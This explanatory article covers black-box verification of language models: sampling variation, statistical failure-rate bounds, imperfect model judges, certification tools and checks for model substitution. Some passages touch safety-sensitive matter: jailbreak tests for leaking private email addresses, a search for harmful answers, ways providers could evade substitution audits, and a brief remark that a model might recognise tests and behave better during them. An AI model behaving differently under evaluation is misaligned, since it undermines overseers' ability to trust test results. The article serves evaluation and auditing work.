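# Black-box verification and self-verification of language models

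## What can be checked when a model only answers queries

Black-box verification tries to establish facts about a language model, usually about its general behavior, by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, without access to its weights or activations. Most people who use, buy or regulate commercial language models have to work this way because the companies that train them tend to keep the internals private. Self-verification works under the same restriction, but its purpose is to get a particular answer right. The model produces several answers to one question and checks each of them, and the resulting scores are used to choose which answer to return.

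### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula known as softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If the scores are $z_1, \dots, z_K$, token $i$ gets the probability

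$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again for the next position.

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a toy case with four possible tokens and scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1 the leading token has a probability of 0.637, so more than a third of draws pick something else. Its probability rises to 0.869 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at temperature 2. Because each token becomes part of the text the model reads next, one different draw early on can lead to a different sentence and sometimes to a different answer. A model therefore has a distribution of answers to a question, and may give the right one nine times in ten.

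Many services offer a temperature of zero, at which the program takes the highest-scoring token every time. This removes the deliberate randomness, but some variation remains. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can change the last digits of a score, which is enough to swap two tokens that nearly tie. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran 32,640 next-token decisions through a small model, first alone and then in batches of 32. The choice changed in 62 cases, all where the top two scores lay within 0.05 of each other. That is only 0.19%, but a long answer contains many decisions. When they had models write out solutions to grade-school maths problems, 53.8% of the texts differed somewhere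 between the two settings before they applied their remedy. Users of hosted models can see variation too. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that identical prompts at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini.

Providers can also serve a new version of a model under the old name without announcing it, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out, so query results describe the model that was served on the day of the test.

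Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of reasoning or chain of thought, before they give a final answer. The model samples these tokens the same way as all the others, and the final answer depends on them, so an error in an early step tends to carry through to the end. Two chains can differ in every line and still reach the same answer. A reader can check the arithmetic in a chain, but the chain is part of the output and does not necessarily record the computation that led to the answer.

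### Levels of access

The usual definitions of black-box and white-box access come from software testing. Black-box access is the ability to send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access adds the ability to inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal activity as it processes an input. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) also counts the ability to retrain the model as part of white-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and white-box access to examining every component as well. It treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because the same training data or design can produce many different models, and only the finished model shows how it will behave.

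What auditors call grey-box access covers a range between black-box and white-box access. Its most useful form here is access to token probabilities. If a model answers "180" to some question, its probability of doing so might be 0.9 or 0.3. Someone who sees the token probabilities can read this off after one query, whereas someone who sees only text has to estimate it by asking many times and counting. The advantage shrinks when the model reasons before answering, because the probability of the final answer is then a sum over all the chains of thought that could have led to it. Tools such as *BEAVER* (2025) use this kind of access to compute firm bounds on the probability that a response has a given property. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class the raw chain of thought as black-box access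 and token probabilities as grey-box. They add that companies may withhold the probabilities because outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and architecture.

A fixed random seed is a weaker addition, because it only makes a test repeatable. The "random" draws come from a deterministic algorithm that starts from a number, the seed, so the same seed produces the same draws. People who run a model on their own machines can get exact repetition this way. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that accepts a seed with each request and keeps the arithmetic independent of the batch, which makes it about 34% slower on average. Seeds are less reliable on a hosted service. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that outputs still diverged occasionally across thousands of fixed-seed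 queries to OpenAI's service. Even when seeds work perfectly, ten runs with the same seed count as only one observation of the model, and using ten different seeds reveals no more about its failure rate than ten runs without a set seed.

### Testing and verification

Unlike testing, which looks for failures, verification supports a stated claim, so it needs a precise specification of the property, including which inputs it covers and what counts as a failure. The claim that a model "gives safe medical advice" is too vague to verify. A much more precise specification would be that, for any question that names a medicine on a given list and a patient's weight, the dose in the reply matches the medicine's leaflet.

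A judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, also has to decide whether each output meets the specification. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) calls this judge an oracle, a term from software engineering. A short program can judge a dose by comparing two numbers, but free-form medical advice needs a doctor or a second model in the doctor's place, and any mistakes this judge makes end up in the results.

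One wrong answer, such as an incorrect drug dose, proves that the model can fail. Correct answers are harder to interpret. If a tester picks 1,000 questions on a hunch and the model answers them all correctly, the result covers only those questions. The same result would support a numerical claim about the rest of a defined population if the tester had drawn the questions from it at random. A report of "1,000 questions, no errors" is therefore incomplete unless it also states how the tester chose the questions.

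### Three claims about one model

Suppose a company offers a model that answers questions about medicine doses. A parent names a medicine and says the child weighs 18 kg. The leaflet for this hypothetical medicine sets a single dose at 10 mg per kilogram, and the model replies "180 mg".

The parent wants to know whether this answer is right, and can find out with the leaflet and one multiplication. The model's record on other questions is irrelevant, since a model can get this dose right or wrong whether it is poor or excellent overall.

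A hospital thinking of buying the service wants to know instead whether the model gives a wrong dose on fewer than, say, 1% of questions of this kind. It has to define "of this kind" (which medicines, which weights, whether misspelt questions count), draw questions at random from that population and have a judge mark the replies. The result is a certificate, which states a bound on the model's behaviour and the assumptions and confidence level under which it holds. *Lumos* (2025) contains a real specification of this sort. It generates multiple-choice questions from a database of medical knowledge, each asking which drug treats one disease and is contraindicated for another, shuffles the options, and takes the correct answer from the database. Such a certificate is only as good as the sampling behind it, and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) treats this dependence as part of the main drawback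 of statistical methods. The certificate also does little to reassure the parent, because it can be true even if the model answers 10,000 questions a day and gives nearly 100 wrong doses.

A regulator might want more still, namely that the model never gives a wrong dose on any such question. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, write claims of this form as

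$$\forall w \in D:\ R(M(w)) = 1$$

where $D$ is the set of inputs, $M(w)$ is the model's output on input $w$, and $R$ equals 1 when the output has the required property. They note that a checker who can only send queries needs, in the worst case, a number of queries on the order of the size of $D$, because the one failure may sit in whichever input nobody has tried. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ possible texts of just 20 tokens. Most of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones are also far too many to list. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, make the point with the question "Are you a robot?", which users can phrase in a nearly endless number of ways. Sampling makes matters worse, since a correct reply to an input today does not rule out a wrong reply to the same input tomorrow.

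Shrinking the set of inputs can sometimes make a complete check possible. If the company replaced the text box with a form offering 40 medicines and 100 weights, there would be 4,000 possible questions. If the server always gave the same reply to the same question, someone could check them all by asking each one once.

### From layer-by-layer proofs to black-box methods

Researchers first tried to prove claims about every input on much smaller networks, with white-box access. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, exhaustively searched a small region of slightly altered versions of an image for one that the network would classify differently, working layer by layer. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that this method is certain to find a misclassification if the region contains one. Katz, Barrett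 and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, instead treated the whole network as one large system of constraints, and proved properties of a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

These methods have improved much, but they still cannot handle language models. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the yearly contest between the leading tools. The largest network in the contest is an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights), and its specifications concern small changes to the pixels of given images. The sentence-classification benchmark uses networks with about 4,000 parameters. Another benchmark is meant to encourage work on transformers, the architecture behind language models. Its models have fewer than 80,000 parameters because the team that proposed it shrank them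 to make verification feasible. Large language models commonly have more than 10 billion parameters.

In a 2023 survey, Huang and colleagues judged layer-by-layer search and related verification techniques computationally impractical for large language models, and proposed that research turn to black-box methods. They found that most existing black-box methods dealt with image models, and that the few for text did not scale to models that large. They wrote of a "conspicuous absence" of research on verifying large language models. Certification tools such as *Lumos* have since begun to fill this gap.

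The same chapter of the survey also describes self-verification, in which the model assumes that one of its answers is true and tries to recover facts removed from the original question. In the example, this would give the parent some evidence that "180 mg" fits the question, but weaker evidence than the leaflet, because it comes from the same model that produced the dose. It would not help the hospital or the regulator, because a high score on one answer gives no upper bound on how often the model fails. Self-verification is therefore not one of the missing verification methods, though a reader could easily mistake it for one.

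### Solvers, verifiers and judges

A model is called the solver when it produces answers, and each of its answers to the same question is a candidate answer. The verifier accepts, rejects or scores candidates. It may be a separate program, a second model or, in self-verification, the solver itself with a different prompt. The verifier has to work without access to the correct answer, since it would not be needed if that answer were available. The judge is used to measure how good the verifier is, which requires knowing which answers are correct.

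Two numbers describe a verifier that accepts or rejects answers. The true acceptance rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Suppose the dosing model gives 100 answers, the judge marks 80 correct and 20 wrong, and the verifier accepts 72 of the correct ones and 8 of the wrong ones. Its true acceptance rate is 72/80, or 90%, and its false acceptance rate is 8/20, or 40%. Neither rate is enough to judge a verifier alone, since a verifier that accepts everything has a true acceptance rate of 100%. Like the hospital's claim, both rates describe behaviour over a population of questions, so a verifier measured on doses for children may do much worse on drug interactions.

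## Bounding a model's failure rate by sampling

The hospital can check whether the dosing model fails on fewer than 1% of its questions by counting the wrong replies in a random sample and computing an upper bound on the failure rate. The method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, is simple, but meeting its assumptions is much harder.

### The procedure

The specification consists of a distribution of inputs and a failure rule. To produce a random question from the distribution, the hospital draws a medicine in proportion to how often its doctors prescribe it, then a weight from patient records, then a wording from a log of real questions. Under the failure rule, a reply might fail if its dose differs from the leaflet's by more than 5%, or if it contains no dose. The hospital has to decide in advance how to classify awkward cases like the missing dose, since they can change the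 count a great deal. For this reason, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected incidents under three definitions of failure. The strictest counts only harmful replies, the next adds other replies in which the model did not refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish.

The hospital then draws $n$ questions independently and sends each one in a fresh session, with the settings its staff will use. A judge marks every reply. The hospital also needs a rule for questions that get no reply, because dropping the ones that made the server time out would change the population.

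If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the number of failures $X$ follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(X=k)=\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the highest failure rate that the result does not rule out. After $x$ failures, the one-sided bound $p_U$ is the solution of

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{n-k}=\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. At this rate, a result as good as the observed one would turn up only 5% of the time. Statisticians call the bound exact because it holds at every sample size without approximation. Software usually computes it as the $1-\alpha$ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $x+1$ and $n-x$, the form that Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, use. With no failures only one term of the sum remains, and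 the one-sided bound becomes

$$p_U = 1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

For 300 trials without a failure, this gives a bound of about 0.99%, so the hospital could report a failure rate below 1%. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound to 1.57%.

Many papers report a two-sided interval instead, which adds a lower bound $p_L$ and splits $\alpha$ between the two ends:

$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{n-k}=\frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{n-k}=\frac{\alpha}{2}$$

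After 300 trials with no failures, the two-sided 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0 to 1.22%. Its upper end is higher than the one-sided 95% bound of 0.99% because the two-sided interval allows only half of the 5% error probability at that end. A buyer who cares only about whether the rate is too high can use the one-sided bound, but has to say so, since the same data give two different figures.

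The 95% means that, whatever the true failure rate is, at most 5% of tests run this way will produce a bound below it. The chance that this particular model meets the bound may not be 95%, because it depends on what the hospital believed about the model before the test.

A complete certificate for the hospital would state that, with one-sided 95% confidence, the model fails on fewer than 1% of questions drawn by the given procedure and judged by the given rule. It would also list the endpoint, date, temperature and any standing instructions, and report how often the judge errs.

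### How many trials a claim needs

Solving the zero-failure formula for $n$ gives the number of failure-free trials a claim requires. At one-sided 95% confidence, a bound of 1% requires 299 trials, a bound of 0.1% requires 2,995, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million. As a rule of thumb, the bound is three divided by the number of trials.

Each observed failure raises the number of trials needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control policies rather than language models, requires 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two for a 5% bound at one-sided 90% confidence. The requirement grows quickly as the observed rate approaches the target, so a model with a true failure rate of 0.9% is very hard to certify at 1%.

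Testers also have to fix the number of trials before the results come in. Suppose the hospital plans 299 questions, sees one failure and continues to 473, where one failure would still give a bound under 1%. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would pass this two-step test about 7.6% of the time, instead of 5%. Testers who want to decide when to stop as they see results need a bound that remains valid when they do so. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) provides one for a related quantity, the probability that the next input triggers a type of failure not yet seen in testing.

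How much evidence a run without failures provides depends on which failure rates are being compared. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much such a run lowers the odds that a model fails at a given rate rather than at half that rate. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, 138 prompts without a failure halve the odds, and 458 cut them to a tenth. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for both. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 prompts without a failure only multiply the odds by 0.77, which is very weak evidence. Even 100,000 prompts without a failure cannot halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

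Kaur concludes that benchmarks can certify common harms but that rare, catastrophic ones need other evidence. A test that separates safe models from unsafe ones more sharply could provide it. If an attack succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attempt would provide about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 prompts without a failure at the 0.1% rate. Using such a test requires knowing both percentages, and Kaur's are only illustrations.

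### When the judge makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume a perfect judge, but a language model marking free-form advice will miss some failures and flag some good replies.

Suppose the judge flags 2% of outputs. People have checked its work and found that it catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of good outputs. Write $\theta$ for the true failure rate, $t$ for the share of failures that the judge catches and $f$ for the share of good outputs that it flags. The share of all outputs that it flags is then

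$$r = t\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

and rearranging gives

$$\hat\theta=\frac{r-f}{t-f}=\frac{0.02-0.01}{0.80-0.01}\approx 1.3\%$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends an equivalent form, which estimates accuracy, for language-model judges. In 10,000 outputs with these rates, the judge would correctly flag about 101 failures, wrongly flag about 99 good replies, and miss another 25 failures.

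The raw flag rate is too high in this case, but it can also be too low. If the model failed on 10% of questions, the same judge would flag only 8.9%. The two kinds of error cancel out only at a failure rate of about 4.8%.

The estimate also needs correcting when the judge flags nothing. After 300 replies without a flag, the hospital can bound the flag rate at 0.99%. But the judge catches only 80% of failures, so the failure rate could be as high as 0.99% divided by 0.80, or 1.24%, which no longer meets the hospital's target.

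The judge's own rates are estimates, and their uncertainty has to go into the result. If the judge marks $n$ outputs, and people have labelled $m_1$ failures and $m_0$ good outputs to measure its rates, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{(t-f)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n}+(1-\hat\theta)^2\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}+\hat\theta^2\frac{t(1-t)}{m_1}\right]$$

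Lee and colleagues' interval adds small-sample adjustments to this formula, but the plain version shows the size of the effect. Suppose the judge marked 10,000 outputs. If the hospital treated the 80% and 1% rates as exact, it would report a two-sided 95% interval of 0.9% to 1.6%. But if those rates were estimated from 100 failures, of which the judge caught 80, and 1,000 good outputs, of which it flagged 10, the interval would widen to between 0.4% and 2.1%. Having the judge mark a million outputs would barely narrow it, because about four fifths of the variance comes from estimating the false-alarm rate from only ten false alarms. Labeling more good outputs by hand would narrow it more. Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot to find out which kind of label is more valuable.

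Using a judge may not save any work. If people marked 1,100 randomly drawn outputs themselves and found the same 1.3% failing, their interval would be about 0.6% to 1.9%, narrower than the judge-assisted one from the same number of human labels. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derives the conditions under which a judge does help. It also turns the correction into a one-sided test. With the numbers above, certifying a failure rate below 3% would require a flag rate under about 2.75%. A model failing on exactly 3% of questions would have an average flag rate of 3.37%, and the gap allows for uncertainty in both the flag rate and the judge's own rates. In the paper's simulations, every practical method did worse than a test that was given the judge's exact rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a small human-labelled set with a large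 judge-labelled one, and adds limits on how bad the judge can be.

A judge's error rates can also change with the model it is judging. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark answers to biology questions from two models. The denominator of the correction, $t-f$, was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Dividing by 0.09 magnifies any error elevenfold. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same judge rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was the worse one. The labeled answers therefore have to come from the model under test, and a new version of that model needs new labels.

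### Specifications written as programs

*Lumos*, the certification tool that generates questions from a medical database, is a small programming language for this procedure. Each specification is a program that first sets the confidence level, the number of samples $n$ and the type of bound, then defines one random trial. The trial code draws items from a graph (a network of labelled points and links), inserts them into a text template, queries the model and passes the reply to a judge. The tool runs this code $n$ times and can then compute a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval.

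This format can cover properties that involve more than one reply. One specification tests conversations by drawing a path of three related questions, each of which invites a harmful reply. The model passes only if all three replies are safe. Another specification tests for bias by comparing the replies to two requests that differ only in whether they describe a male or a female engineer.

In the new driving specifications, a simulator renders a road scene with a random layout, and a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, answers a question about it. The intervals below bound the probability of a correct answer at 95% confidence.

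| Scenario | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | Llava-1.5-7B | 0.89–0.96 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Right turn | Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.78–0.88 | 0.03–0.10 |
| Braking | Llava-1.5-7B | 0.19–0.30 | 0.58–0.71 |
| Braking | Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.49–0.61 | 0.79–0.90 |
| Object recognition | Llava-1.5-7B | 0.58–0.73 | 0.48–0.63 |
| Object recognition | Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.76–0.88 | 0.81–0.91 |

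*Lumos* gives the sample size as 200 per specification, but some of the figures fit 250 better. For example, Qwen2-VL's accuracy on right turns in clear weather was 83.2%, which is 208 out of 250 but would be 166.4 out of 200. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusions.

The most striking result is Qwen2-VL's poor performance on right turns in the rain, but how bad it is depends on what counts as a failure. The road is always clear in these tests, so the correct answer is always "yes, a right turn is possible". In one failure, the model answered that a turn was not advisable because visibility was poor, which a driving instructor might accept. The same caution could explain why the model does better on braking in the rain than in clear weather. Llava's braking failures are more worrying, since in one of them it answered that there was no need to stop for a barrier straight ahead.

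Another set of specifications tests whether a model reveals a private email address after a random jailbreak, which is text written to make a model ignore its safety training. Each trial uses BEAVER, the tool that computes bounds from token probabilities, instead of sampling one reply. Averaged over ten specifications, the bounds on the chance that the address stays private were 0.39 to 0.90 for Llama-3.2 3B and 0.52 to 0.76 for Qwen-3 4B. Ordinary sampling, with one reply per prompt, gave 0.94 to 0.99 for both models. *Lumos* attributes the gap to the default sampling settings, under which a model produces only some of the replies that BEAVER accounts for.

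### Many answers to one prompt

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model's answer to a single fixed prompt is harmful. All the randomness comes from sampling the model's tokens, so independent samples are easy to get, but the bound covers only that prompt.

Their sampled interval is the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, which requires only queries and a judge. In most of their experiments, the judge is a short list of banned words. They allowed each method about 1,000 generated tokens, and sampling found no harmful answer in any of the reported comparisons. For a question about explosives put to Microsoft's Phi-4, the 95% interval ran from 0 to about 0.26 in most settings, which corresponds to only about 12 complete answers. For a similar question put to Llama 3.2 3B, the upper bound was between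 0.038 and 0.052. The lower bound is always zero when sampling finds no failures.

Nazeri and colleagues' main contribution is a better lower bound. The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of any one answer is the product of the token probabilities along its path. They search the tree for harmful answers and add up the probabilities of those they find. This total cannot exceed the true probability of a harmful answer, however poor the search, so the lower bound holds with certainty. Under their rule, nothing that follows a harmful passage can make it harmless, so once a partial answer breaks the rule, they can count its whole probability without searching its continuations.

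To search efficiently, the method records the model's internal activity on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers and computes the difference between the two averages. It then explores the branches whose activity lies most in that direction, favoring the more likely ones. Computing the bound requires token probabilities for the sum and internal activity for the search, so someone who can only query the model cannot do it.

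For Llama, the lower bounds reached $6\times10^{-7}$ at the same budget of 1,000 tokens, while for Phi-4 they stayed below about $3\times10^{-14}$. These bounds prove that a harmful answer is possible, and the search also produces examples that developers can train against. But the bounds do not show that harmful answers are rare, because the true probability for Llama at temperature 1 could still be anywhere between roughly $4\times10^{-7}$ and 5%.

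### What invalidates a certificate

The binomial formula assumes that every trial is an independent draw from the same population. Repeated or related inputs break this assumption. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* draws 100 replies to each of 90 prompts to estimate how often each prompt leads to a failure. If a tester saw no failures in a set like this and counted 9,000 independent trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.033%. But if each prompt either always fails or never does, the set contains only 90 observations about the population of prompts, and the bound should be 3.3%.

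Sampling repeated replies helps to decide whether a single prompt is safe. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority verdict over 20 replies only 92.5% of the time. But when estimating a rate over a population of prompts, sampling a new prompt improves the estimate more than sampling a second reply to an old one.

Software can also make trials dependent. If the server carries over earlier conversations or returns stored replies, one trial affects the next. *Lumos* requires every external tool to start each trial afresh and to behave the same way throughout the test. The same applies to the judge, which needs a new session for every reply.

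Reusing test questions is a subtler problem. Suppose a developer writes 20 versions of the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), tests each on 299 questions and keeps one that made no mistakes. If every version fails on 1% of questions and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one makes no mistakes by luck. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of wrongly passing a version by the number of versions tested. Each version would then need to answer 597 questions without a mistake.

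Jawad and colleagues use this correction to choose system prompts for models that block attacks on other models. The correction works only if the developer writes all the candidate prompts before looking at the test results. For developers who want to keep rewriting their prompts, Jawad and colleagues offer a second method, which gives access to the malicious test examples only through a program. The program first estimates a bound from the training data, and often reveals only that the protected examples support it. Each time they don't, it releases a rounded figure and uses up part of a fixed budget. The search has to stop when the budget runs out.

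A certificate may also no longer hold when people start using the model differently. If a fifth of next year's questions concern medicines that the test never covered, the test sets no limit on the failure rate for those questions. The overall rate could then be nearly 21%, even if the 0.99% bound still holds for the rest. Similarly, the failure rate in actual use can exceed the bound if the model recognises tests and behaves better during them.

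Changing the sampling settings can have the same effect, even with the same questions. In an example from Nazeri and colleagues, one model gave no harmful answers to a prompt at temperature 0.7 and four to the same prompt at 1.0. A test at the lower temperature would not support any claim about the higher one.

### Checking that the endpoint still serves the same model

The provider might make changes even if the hospital makes none. A company that hosts an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) saves money by quietly serving a smaller model or a quantized version, which stores the weights at lower precision. It may also reroute requests when its servers are busy. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how well a customer could detect such substitutions.

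The basic tool is a two-sample test. The customer collects replies from the endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model, using the same prompts and settings, and tests whether both sets could have come from one distribution. Cai and colleagues use a test proposed by Gao, Liang and Guestrin in 2024, which measures the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

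Here $x$ and $x'$ are replies from the endpoint, $y$ and $y'$ are replies from the trusted copy, and $k$ counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. If the two models are the same, replies from different sets resemble each other as much as replies within a set, and the expression is zero apart from chance variation. To allow for this variation, the customer pools all the replies, splits them at random many times and recomputes the expression for each split. If few of the random splits give a value as large as the original value, the two distributions probably differ.

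This test detected quantization in fewer than 20% of simulated audits of the smaller models that Cai and colleagues tried, and usually in about 5%, the false-alarm rate. It did better on larger models. Other text-only methods also performed poorly. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style had around 50% accuracy on quantized versions, no better than guessing, although earlier work had told unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% when quantized.

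A provider that wants to cheat can make detection even harder by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. When a fifth of the replies came from the quantized model, the two-sample test did no better than chance. The provider can also route well-known benchmark questions to the genuine model, or instruct a substitute to give the advertised name when asked. If the provider withholds the temperature setting, the customer can't tell whether a low benchmark score comes from a high temperature or a different model.

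Log probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) are a much stronger signal, but many providers do not supply them. Jawad and colleagues note that Anthropic's interface for Claude has no option to return them and that OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests for them.

A positive result does not prove dishonesty either. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries at temperature zero to several providers of two open-weight models and never got an exact match with the output of their own copies, probably because of differences in hardware and software. They found trusted hardware the most robust solution. A protected area of the processor can attest which model it is running, and in their benchmark this reduced total throughput by less than 3% under heavy load. But the provider has to agree to install the hardware.

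*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) studies partial substitution by relays, which resell access to other companies' models. It builds reference profiles of 16 models from 10 families by querying known endpoints, then compares a relay's replies with those profiles. It tests for complete substitution and also estimates the share of requests sent to another model.

Without the weights, the hospital has no trusted copy of a proprietary model. It can still save a set of replies on the day of the certification test and compare new replies with them each month. This checks for drift, meaning a change in the endpoint's behaviour over time, but cannot establish which model the endpoint originally served. Drift matters more for the certificate, because if the provider was already mixing two models during the test, the bound covers that mixture, provided that the proportions stay the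 same and the provider did not treat test questions differently. If replies in a later month differ significantly, the hospital has reason to run the certification again, but a non-significant difference is only weak reassurance because these tests often miss quantization.

### Fingerprints that an owner plants

A model's "fingerprint" can mean either a reference profile that customers use to identify it or a signature that its owner builds in before release. Owners add these signatures so that they can recognise the model later if somebody copies it and sells access to it under another name. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe a recent method, called SimPrint, in *From Bits to Beliefs*.

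SimPrint turns an eight-character signature into 192 bits and assigns each bit to an ordinary question with two reasonable answers. For about half of the questions, the model's natural answer already matches the required bit. The owner edits the weights of one layer so that the model gives the required answer to the rest. To check a suspect service, the owner asks all 192 questions and decodes the replies. The 192 bits form 24 blocks of eight. The signature needs only eight blocks' worth of bits and the rest is redundancy, so the owner can recover the signature even if up to eight blocks are wrong or up to 16 are unreadable. The owner must also register the signature and the secret key in advance. Otherwise anyone could query a model first and then invent a key that decodes its answers into their own signature.

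In every reported test on three open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the signature survived further training, the removal of some weights, quantization and merging with another model. Several older fingerprints disappeared completely under at least some of these conditions. The planted answers reduced average benchmark accuracy by at most 0.02.

An owner wants a fingerprint to survive such changes, but a customer checking an endpoint wants to detect them. If the hospital's dosing model carried such a fingerprint, a version reduced to 4 bits per weight could still pass the owner's check, even if it gave wrong doses far more often than the certificate allowed.

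## Claims about every input, and behaviour that queries miss

The hospital's sampling puts an upper bound on how often the dosing model fails, but the regulator wants to know that it never fails. Queries alone cannot show this unless they cover every input, because the model may fail on an input that nobody has tried. Casper and colleagues point out more generally that guarantees about a black-box system need some additional assumption.

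A useful assumption lets results on tested inputs support conclusions about untested ones. It might limit how fast the output can change, or which changes to the input are considered. Another approach adds randomness to the system so that a limit holds by construction.

### Limits on how fast the output can change

A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple $K$ of the change in its input:

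$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le K\,|x-y|$$

Anyone who knows $K$ can bound all the values between two queried points. If the queries are at $a$ and $b$, every $x$ between them satisfies

$$\frac{f(a)+f(b)}{2}-\frac{K(b-a)}{2}\ \le\ f(x)\ \le\ \frac{f(a)+f(b)}{2}+\frac{K(b-a)}{2}$$

Suppose an image classifier gives a photo a score and labels it a stop sign if the score is above 0.5. The tester varies only the brightness, from 0 to 1, and knows that $K$ is 1. Queries at the two ends return 0.9 and 0.8. The score in between could fall as low as 0.35, so the classifier might miss the sign at some brightness. A third query, at 0.5, returns 0.85. This raises the lower bound to 0.625 for the darker half of the range and 0.575 for the brighter half. Both bounds are above 0.5, so three queries are enough to show that the classifier labels the photo a stop sign at every brightness from 0 to 1.

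DeepGO, one of the black-box tools in the 2023 survey by Huang and colleagues, uses this property to compute which outputs a network can reach from a set of inputs. Its extended version, DeepAgn, works on any Lipschitz continuous feedforward or recurrent network (recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time).

$K$ is hard to find. Queries can give a lower bound on $K$ but not an upper bound, because the function may be steeper between two tested points. An auditor therefore has to take $K$ on trust or derive it from the weights. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that, even with the weights, bounds on $K$ for a whole network tend to be very loose, and computing it exactly around one input is intractable in general.

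The number of queries also grows quickly with the number of things that can vary. Testing three values of one brightness setting takes three queries, but testing every combination of three values for ten pixels takes 59,049, and for 100 pixels more than $10^{47}$. The approach works best when a few numbers describe every change of interest. For example, GeoRobust, another tool in the survey, looks for the worst geometric transformation of an image, such as a rotation.

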